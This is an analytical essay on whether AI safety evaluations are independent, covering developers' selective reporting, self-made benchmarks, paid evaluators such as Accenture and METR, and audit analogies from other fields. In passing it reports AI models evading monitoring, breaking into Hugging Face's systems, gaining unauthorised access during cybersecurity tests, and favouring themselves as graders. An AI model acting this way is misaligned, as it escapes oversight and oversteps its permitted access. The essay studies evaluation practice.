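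### What developers leave out

Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in launch announcements, none of which was about safety or bias. The researchers did not include system cards, where developers usually put such results, so the finding is about what companies advertise. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, which are longer than announcements, and found technical categories in over 90 per cent of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

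For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They rated how fully each one covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A rating of 0 meant it contained no evaluation of the subject, and 3 meant it gave enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

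That comparison exaggerates the difference between the two groups. The researchers found many of the outside evaluations by searching for papers on these subjects, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias tests in detail. They included developers' reports whether or not the reports mentioned bias.

The changes over time are more informative because they compare developers' reports with one another. The average rating for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Developers once reported these costs, so difficulty alone can't explain the decline. Reporting on bias also declined, but less steadily. Its average rating was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third, with different models in the sample each time.

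The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often ran only if they helped to sell the product, affected business metrics or were required by regulation. These accounts describe selective reporting, but ten interviews can't show how common it is.

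None of these studies counts the tests that developers ran but did not report. An empty section in a system card could mean that the developer got a bad result, never ran the test, or thought nobody would be interested. To tell which, researchers would need the developer's internal records or a list of planned tests that it had published in advance.

### Developers' own benchmarks

Developers increasingly report scores on tests they wrote themselves. In Baack and colleagues' sample, 36 benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that used them on its own models, and about half of these were published in 2025. OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made.

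No published study seems to have tested whether these benchmarks favour their makers' models. This could happen without any cheating, because a company that considers a skill important will probably both train its models in it and write a benchmark for it. To measure the effect, researchers could compare the maker's lead on its own benchmark with its lead on independent tests of the same skill. If OpenAI's models led Anthropic's by 6 points on OpenAI's benchmarks and by 2 points on similarly difficult independent ones, OpenAI's advantage from using its own benchmarks would be about 4 points. The researchers would need many benchmarks from several developers, because any two tests of a skill differ in other ways.

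Tests that AI models write or mark provide some indirect evidence. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that letting a model write the test questions could change which model ranked higher. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had 11 models grade one another's conversations and corrected for how generous each grader was. Every model favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average, and the weakest model gave itself an extra 12.9 points.

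Other studies found no such advantage. In *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand software version rules, no model did significantly better on questions written by its own company's models, and Gemini did about 14 points worse. But each company's models had written only 60 of the questions. At scores around 80 per cent, the gap between a model's results on 60 questions and on 120 others has a standard error of about 6 points, so the study could easily have missed a 5-point advantage. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), which examined how models discuss their makers' controversies, found that judge models from seven companies did not significantly favour their own company. Together, the studies suggest that self-preference depends on the task, but they don't settle whether benchmarks written by a company's staff favour its models.

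OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model it tested, on computer tasks it had selected to provoke misbehaviour. To make the comparison fair, it gave the models generic tools and left out the extra protections that its own products normally have. This was reasonable, but the result also depends on how OpenAI selected the tasks. The test was probably harder on Astra if OpenAI chose tasks on which its own earlier models had misbehaved, but it favoured Astra if OpenAI chose them using competitors' models.

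### Reasons to disclose faults

A clean safety result helps a developer justify releasing a model, which gives it a reason to avoid tests that might find faults. But a developer can also benefit from disclosing a fault. Users and outside testers will probably discover many faults after release, and a company that reports them first can explain them in its own words and describe what it has done about them. Disclosure may also make its other claims more believable.

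Developers do publish unfavourable results about their own models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models had. OpenAI disclosed in its launch material that Astra sometimes tries to evade monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* credited OpenAI for disclosing this but noted that the company was selling a product with a problem it hadn't solved. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine developers published numerical safety results and that six compared new versions with old ones. In one example it gives, xAI corrected an error in the company's earlier reporting.

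These cases show that developers do disclose some bad news, but they may choose the faults that do them the least harm. A system card usually accompanies a release, so the company has decided to release the model despite the faults listed. Disclosure also varies by subject. In the third quarter of 2025, developers' reports averaged 1.36 out of 3 for sensitive content, which any user can check, but 0.18 for environmental impact and zero for the working conditions of data labellers, which outsiders mostly can't measure.

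Developers' reporting on bias has declined since 2022 even though outsiders can test for it, so the chance of being found out doesn't fully explain what developers report. The interviews suggest that customers and politics also matter, and that developers test heavily for offensive output because business customers worry about it. Companies may also keep energy figures private because competitors could use them to estimate how much computing power went into a model.

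### The case for testing in-house

Developers can test things that outsiders can't reach. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share weights, but Mythos 5 was not publicly available when Fable 5 came out. Independent testers could therefore measure those weights only through Fable 5's classifiers, which blocked nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to Vals AI. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to expose its private questions. Only developers have full records of a model's training data, costs and labour.

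In-house testing is also faster. A developer can test unfinished versions during training and fix faults before release, whereas an outside evaluator may need one or two weeks with a model that is nearly ready to launch. Developers also know how their products work, and Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's internal red team, told a 2024 workshop that this knowledge helps testers understand the harm a product could do (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). At the same workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence warned that evaluations can be biased when companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

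Both points can be right, because running a test and deciding whether to publish the result are separate jobs. Access, speed and expertise are good reasons for a developer's staff to run tests, but much weaker reasons for the developer to have sole control over publication. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Developers also choose to impose some of the obstacles that outsiders face. Anthropic could have exempted the ARC Prize Foundation from its retention rule, although it may have had security reasons for applying the rule to everyone.

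Even a thorough and honest internal test covers only the version tested. The name "deepseek-chat" referred to a series of different systems over 19 months, and Google automatically points some of its model names to the latest stable version. *Silent Updates* found that developers had no public way to link their safety results to the exact model in use. A customer reading an accurate system card may therefore be unable to confirm that it describes the model they are using.

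## Payment of safety testers by the companies they test

A developer that wants people to believe its safety results can hire an outside firm to produce them. The firm has a reason to please the developer, because the developer can hire another firm next time. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays, after the bond market, where issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind with the consultancy Accenture.

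### When leniency pays

Suppose a tester finds a serious fault in a client's model and can either report it plainly or play it down. Let *V* be the value of the repeat business that the tester would lose by being strict, *q* the chance that somebody later exposes a lenient report, and *L* the tester's loss if that happens. Leniency gains *V* and costs *qL* on average, so a tester that cares only about money stays strict only if

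*qL* > *V*.

If the repeat business is worth $5 million and exposure would cost $40 million, *q* must exceed 5/40, or 12.5 per cent.

*V* is higher when one client provides much of the tester's income or also buys other services from it, and lower when few competitors could do the work. Some clients will keep a strict tester because they want to know about faults, or because a tester that never finds any is not credible. If being strict raises the chance of losing the contract by only 40 percentage points, the tester's expected loss is $2 million rather than $5 million, and *q* has to exceed only 5 per cent.

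*L* grows with the number of other clients who would leave, and is higher if the tester could face legal liability or lose a licence. But a firm can't lose more than it is worth. A start-up that depends on one developer's fees therefore has the worst combination, a high *V* and a low *L*.

The chance that a lenient report is caught, *q*, depends on whether anyone else can repeat the test and whether staff can safely report what they saw. If an inspector rechecked 20 per cent of a tester's reports and recognised a lenient one 70 per cent of the time, *q* would be 14 per cent, just enough to keep the tester in the first example strict.

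Milder forms of leniency are harder to expose. A tester who invents a result may get caught, but hardly anybody will notice one who stops searching a day early or picks the gentler of two defensible wordings. At a *q* of 2 per cent, the expected loss is only $0.8 million, so the model predicts many small adjustments and little outright fraud. In the model, leniency is also a deliberate choice, but testers who depend on a client may come to share its point of view, and fear of exposure will do little to restrain people who think they are being fair.

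The people who gain from leniency may also differ from those who bear the losses. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion a year, and the firm collapsed after the fraud came out. Even ten more years of Enron's fees would have come to less than 6 per cent of one year's revenue, so the firm as a whole risked far more by being lenient than it could gain. Leniency made more sense for the partners who handled Enron's account, because their careers depended on that client and most of the loss fell on colleagues elsewhere.

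### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Accenture will provide Anthropic with embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will red-team models, assess alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and test safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work.

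Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for such evaluation over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026) reported that they were "committing" the money, which is stronger than Anthropic's own wording. The combined figure covers investment by both companies, so it does not show how much Accenture will earn in fees. Spread evenly, each company's investment would be at least $200 million a year, more than twice the UK AI Security Institute's yearly budget.

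Anthropic will fund the work directly. In the same announcement, it said the money should instead come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). This is unusually frank, but it doesn't change Accenture's incentives. Direct payment was not the only option, since a month later Anthropic gave similar access to a team from METR, which relies on donors. But it may have been the only quick way to pay for testing on this scale.

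Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic (2025)). Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use the coding tool Claude Code, in what the companies called its largest deployment so far, according to TechInformed's *Accenture, Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30,000 employee training program*.

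Accenture has some bargaining power because it is a large customer that Anthropic wouldn't want to lose. But Accenture also earns money by helping its own clients use Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe would make that work harder to sell. *V* therefore includes more than the evaluation fees. If the fees are worth $5 million, as before, and strictness would also put $50 million of consulting profit at risk, *V* is $55 million. With *L* at $40 million, *q* would have to exceed 137.5 per cent, so even certain exposure would not keep the tester strict.

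But a large firm usually has more to lose. If *L* were $400 million, the threshold would fall to about 14 per cent. Accenture has revenue of roughly $70 billion a year, mostly from clients who are unconnected to Anthropic and who pay partly for Accenture's reputation. The risk of losing that business protects its evaluations better than any start-up's reputation could. The protection is weaker if people at Faculty make the decisions, because Faculty is a far smaller business that may depend heavily on this one contract, as Andersen's Houston partners did on Enron.

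On the day of Anthropic's announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. There is no sign that Accenture's pay depends on its findings, but it has other significant business with Anthropic. The signatories include the heads of Transluce, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, which could gain work if developers stopped hiring consultancies. The condition on other business is still sensible, because the consulting profit in the example above did more damage than the fee.

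In October, Anthropic set a looser standard than the Forum's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independent evaluators as those that hold no equity in the developer and don't depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole could fail the Forum's standard but meet Anthropic's, because Anthropic provides only a small part of its income.

### Testers that limit what they accept

Other testers have drawn the line in different places:

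| Tester | Who pays | What a developer could still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | fees and a wider business partnership |
| Apollo Research | the company tested, at market rates | future fees |
| Transluce | donors, including developers' employees | computing credits and future paid work |
| METR | donors, but no employees of leading developers | free use of models and access for testing |

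Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the organisation's policy of asking for fair market pay that never depends on the outcome. This removes any bonus for a clean result, but a tester paid a flat fee still risks losing future work if the result disappoints the client.

Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, allows paid evaluations but had carried out none by November 2026. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Anthropic employees gave 32 per cent of Transluce's 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees 6 per cent, all as unrestricted donations from their personal wealth. These donors probably hold shares in their employers, so a damaging report could cost them money. But employees who give to a safety tester presumably want strict tests, and a group of individual donors can't threaten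 to withdraw funding as easily as a single company can.

METR refuses cash from AI companies and, unlike Transluce, also refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. Its *Why donate?* presents a wide range of independent donors as the way METR keeps its evaluations trustworthy. In the model, refusing company cash reduces the part of *V* that comes from fees to zero, leaving the value of free models and continued access.

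### The charges against METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give embedded evaluators, such as METR, access like an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove to play that role. Gyges praised METR's professionalism and candour, and criticised Amodei's comparison most harshly. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't send them away.

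Gyges argues that METR is not financially independent because developers give it free tokens, which are the main thing they sell and so are worth cash. These tokens subsidise METR's general work. METR says it uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and Barnes has written that several developers give it ongoing free access even when it isn't testing anything for them.

Neither METR nor Gyges gives the value of the tokens METR has used. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. If each of them used $500 of free tokens on 250 days a year, the tokens would be worth about $3.1 million a year at list prices. Actual use could be several times higher or lower. After its fundraising in 2026, METR could probably afford to buy tokens at that rate, and paying for the ones it uses in research would remove a reasonable objection. METR would still depend on developers for access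 to unreleased models, which it can't buy on the open market.

The charge about shared donors links METR to Anthropic indirectly, through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Gyges points out that the grantmaker's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR separated. According to Gyges, METR also received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

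METR's published list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund but not Coefficient Giving or RAND. The list is incomplete, as it ends with thanks to "many others". Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, a secondary source, puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant to METR at $548,000 and names Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, as the source of the money. This funding chain is shorter than the one through RAND, but the grant is less than 1 per cent of what METR raised in 2026.

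Such donors could push METR's results in either direction. A donor with Anthropic shares gains if METR reassures customers and regulators. But people who give money to METR are mostly worried about AI, and alarming findings confirm their worry. The ties are evidence that METR and Anthropic belong to the same small community, which could bias METR's choice of risks to study more than its assessment of any one company.

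Gyges bases the charge about social ties on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges thinks that many METR employees would have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who can't normally audit people they have lived with or dated. The comparison fairly describes how strict those rules are, but nobody has published the details of particular friendships needed to know how many people at METR would fail them.

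Employment ties are easier to measure. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that one evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic had discussed a job with Anthropic. He also found that a former OpenAI employee had worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist of conflicts omitted the previous job. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR.

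These moves matter because METR's refusal of cash applies to the organisation, while its staff can still hope for a developer's salary. If an unfriendly report lowered an evaluator's chance of a job by 10 percentage points, and the job would pay an extra $1 million a year for three years, the report would cost that person $300,000 on average. An individual's *V* can therefore be substantial even when the organisation's is close to zero. A former employee's bias is harder to predict. Someone who has just left OpenAI may be loyal or resentful, or may still own shares, but also knows where to look for problems.

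Gyges cites a figure of about 35 METR employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that more than a handful of the 35 work on evaluations. Anthropic later brought in six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Gyges is right that six people can't watch everything a company of that size does, though they can investigate a few questions in depth. Being understaffed makes METR more likely to miss problems, which helps Anthropic even if everybody at METR is impartial.

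METR's policy of disclosing conflicts that it can't remove partly answers the charges about ties. METR had also disclaimed the role that Gyges thinks it can't play. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had never meant to claim to be auditing anyone or "providing meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its priority was developing the science of evaluation. This disclaimer has become a weaker answer since METR accepted a place inside Anthropic in an arrangement that Amodei had presented as a way to verify developers' commitments.

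METR's behaviour since then gives some evidence that it is willing to embarrass its host. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The charges about tokens, social ties and size are largely accurate, but none identifies a result that METR softened.

### Measured effects in other fields

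Researchers in other fields have measured how payment affects results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had engineers repeat a random sample of the readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

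Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives, not the kind of auditor. Plants audited under the new system also reduced their pollution.

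The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. In the model, random assignment and pooled fees lowered *V*, while the repeat measurements raised *q*. A reformer who copied only the pooled fees might get a much smaller effect.

Medicine has more data, but from weaker study designs. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 19 to 37 per cent) and 34 per cent more likely to have a favourable overall conclusion.

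Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on the usual quality checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). The bias probably comes from choices these checks don't cover, such as comparing against a weak drug, giving the competing drug at an unsuitable dose, or selecting which trials to publish. A reader who inspected the method of a single sponsored trial could easily find nothing wrong.

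Sponsored trials may also report better results than independent ones because companies pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work. That is less able to explain the results of trials that compare competing drugs directly. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that 90 per cent of the sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's drug. Olanzapine beat risperidone in trials funded by olanzapine's maker but lost to it in trials funded by risperidone's maker, so the drugs' relative quality can't explain both results. AI developers' launch charts, in which each company's model tends to lead, show a similar pattern and may have similar causes.

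The bond rating agency Moody's began charging issuers rather than investors in 1970, while its competitor Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors for corporate ratings until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors were paying Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had more to gain from generous ratings.

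The best-known failures of credit ratings came before the financial crisis of 2008. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt. They found that a leading rating agency often adjusted its own model's results upwards, which let issuers sell a larger part of each bundle with the top rating, AAA. Bundles with bigger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. On average, the AAA portions deserved only BBB by the agency's own standards, which is eight steps lower. The ratings were therefore too high, but payment by issuers wasn't the only possible reason, because the agencies also badly underestimated the risk of a national fall in house prices.

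He, Qian and Strahan (2012) looked more directly at repeat business and found that mortgage securities from large issuers, which brought agencies the most work, later lost more value than similarly rated securities from small issuers. The difference was concentrated in securities sold between 2004 and 2006, at the height of the boom. The result fits the prediction that a high *V* produces leniency. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied competition between agencies and found that ratings by the two established agencies rose and became less informative as a third, Fitch, gained market share, presumably because issuers could now take their business elsewhere.

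### Where the comparison with AI breaks

A second engineer can measure the true level of pollution, but two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because one found a better prompt. A lenient AI tester can therefore attribute a discrepancy to an innocent difference in method, which lowers *q*. For public models, *q* may still be fairly high, because thousands of people try to jailbreak a model as soon as it comes out. It is probably lowest for embedded evaluators' work, such as checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures, because outsiders can't repeat an inspection of internal records.

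The owner of a polluting plant always wants a low reading, and a drug company wants its drug to work, but an AI developer's interests are less consistent. It usually wants to hear that its safeguards are strong, but it may also welcome the publicity from a report that its model is dangerously capable. Payment could therefore lead a tester to overstate both the safeguards and the dangerous capabilities in the same report. A researcher who averaged the two errors might find no bias, because one makes the model look safer and the other makes it look more dangerous.

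Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and each could easily replace its auditor, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so losing one as a client would hurt a tester more. But good testers are also scarce, and a developer that publicly dismissed one would have to explain why. For now, most developers that dislike strict testers can also skip outside testing. This will change in Illinois, where a 2026 law requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits for catastrophic risk from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*. Developers that have to hire an auditor will have more reason to look for a lenient one.

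The studies in other fields measured the effect of money, whereas METR's ties to developers consist mainly of access, free tokens, friendships and possible jobs. Judging by the model, these ties can work in the same way as fees, but the Gujarat trial doesn't show how strong their effect is. The 80 per cent figure came from a system in which false reporting was routine, so it would be a mistake to expect as much of it among AI evaluators.

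No published study seems to have measured whether payment biases AI evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced funding but did not compare results, and Grok 4's low score on the test that xAI paid for is only one case.

A comparison like the Cochrane review's would need more evaluations than system cards currently provide. Suppose unpaid testers reach a favourable conclusion 60 per cent of the time, and payment makes this 27 per cent more likely, raising the rate to 76 per cent. A researcher would need about 130 paid and 130 unpaid evaluations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The 75 system cards in the mapping study cite only about 166 evaluations that outsiders ran, and some of those are too different to compare meaningfully.

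An experiment with two evaluators could help test whether payment affects findings. Anthropic now pays one of its embedded evaluators, Accenture, but not another, METR. It could ask both to answer the same questions about the same models, with the same access and without seeing each other's answers, and let both publish. If Accenture's verdicts were consistently milder, payment could explain the difference, but so could differences in skill. To distinguish between these explanations, a third group could check both reports against the evidence without knowing who wrote which.

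## Access to models and control over what testers may publish

METR takes no fees from Anthropic, but it can't test an unreleased Anthropic model unless Anthropic provides it. It also needs enough time with the model and, for many questions, records that only the company has. As Gyges pointed out, Anthropic grants all of this voluntarily and can withdraw it. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the tester back without breaking a contract or complaining in public.

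Losing access could hurt METR as much as losing a large client hurts a consultancy. Its donors presumably give partly because METR can see things that other researchers can't. It could still test public models without that access, but so can many other groups.

### How dependence on access can change a result

A developer decides how long a tester gets with a model before release. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, with ten working days of access. METR ran only a few tests of its own and got most of its evidence from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

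Short access can make a model look safer even if the tester reports everything it finds. Suppose that a particular fault takes 20 working days to find on average, and that the tester is equally likely to come across it on any day of searching. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then

1 − e^(−*t*/20).

The chance of finding such a fault is 39 per cent in ten days of testing and 94 per cent in 55 days. A tester who writes "we found no such fault" after ten days is telling the truth, but had a 61 per cent chance of missing the fault if it was there.

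A developer can also limit what the tester examines. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

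Some agreements let a developer withdraw before an evaluation ends. METR acknowledges that any company in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report* could have done so, for any reason. If a tester found serious faults at four of ten companies and two of those four withdrew, the published reports would show serious faults at two of eight companies, or 25 per cent instead of 40. A company can benefit from the right to withdraw without using it, because a tester that fears a withdrawal has a reason to soften its findings before the company sees them.

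Many developers review testers' reports before publication. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 test, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR approved the final text, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed. METR was more open about its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a document in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It also explained the differences and recommended the original.

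Readers learn of a redaction only if the tester is allowed to disclose it and chooses to. Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed what METR had removed from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of these removals affected the conclusions. The *Frontier Risk Report* disclosed less about its redactions. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR marked only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR concedes that several details supporting its key claims were removed without a note.

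Self-censorship is the hardest of these effects to detect. If a tester never writes a sentence because it expects the company to object, comparing the first draft with the published report won't reveal the omission. Readers know that METR dropped some unflattering claims from the *Frontier Risk Report* only because METR chose to disclose this.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

METR had tried working inside Anthropic before either company made a general promise. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

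Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts that METR had not yet read, it found a fourth incident in a set that its search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

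In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors to agree. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI, where he is chief executive, would also give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

### The dispute over publication

The two leading companies had also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't edit an evaluator's main findings before they came out, and OpenAI took a similar position within days. On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought a large say over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on two people who knew about the talks. They said that, until at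 least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could carry secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two developers at once. If such a ban covered whole organisations, each testing organisation would depend more on its one developer. If it annoyed that developer and lost access, it would have none left, whereas a tester with access to four developers would still have three.

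Anthropic replied that the report didn't describe all of its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

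METR's October review, published a week later, fits Reuters' account better than it fits Anthropic's reply. METR was not a new firm, as it had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Yet the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), states in its "redaction summary" that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. Anthropic used neither right, and it may have been describing its usual practice to Reuters rather than its contracts. Still, knowing that a veto exists may make a tester write more cautiously.

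### The case for secrecy

Developers have serious reasons for wanting some control over what testers publish. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and that other information, such as how it trains models and how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. A report on weaknesses in a monitoring system, for example, could show people how to evade it. Anthropic's solution is to show the information to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions without the sensitive parts.

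Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator working on site will probably see secrets unrelated to the assessment. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, and making them wait before they join a competitor. They also mention a less sympathetic worry, that evaluators may uncover improper conduct that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to legal action. A single passage can be both secret and embarrassing. If a report shows that a company skipped a safety check to finish a training run sooner, the details of that run may be a real trade secret, but removing them may also remove the evidence that the company skipped the check.

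An evaluator who sees a document with and without its redactions can check whether a company is abusing its right to redact. Anthropic gave METR both drafts of its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR concluded in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the redactions were justified on balance. For the next such report, Anthropic gave METR five passages that had been cut from the public version (METR, 2026). These checks protect readers against a dishonest developer only if the readers trust METR.

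Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views instead of having to trust the evaluators' judgement. A company can easily hire an overly friendly evaluator if the evaluator publishes only a verdict, but this is harder if other experts can see which tests the evaluator ran and how it interpreted them. Cotra also observes that safety researchers learn how competitors handle problems mainly from public documents, because sharing such details privately is socially and legally difficult.

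Her argument is strongest for information about safeguards, which the whole industry would benefit from copying, and weaker for information about what makes a model better. To check whether AI is speeding up a company's research, a reader needs figures on its training methods and computing power, which are the figures a competitor would most like to have.

### METR's access to Anthropic

On 15 October, two days after Reuters' report, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six team members had company equipment and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that they could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive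 findings.

Over the next three weeks, METR published two substantial pieces of work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which has a public version and a longer private one.

#### The October review of misalignment risk

The first, dated 20 October, fell under the older terms that included a veto. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's private report. They were checking the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic didn't intend.

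Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to how it had trained the models to behave well. They thought the report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The private report also contained examples that made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

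Readers can't check the claim that the withheld material was less flattering than the published material, because the examples remain secret. But a tester anxious to please Anthropic would probably have left this criticism out, since hardly anybody outside the company could have known about it.

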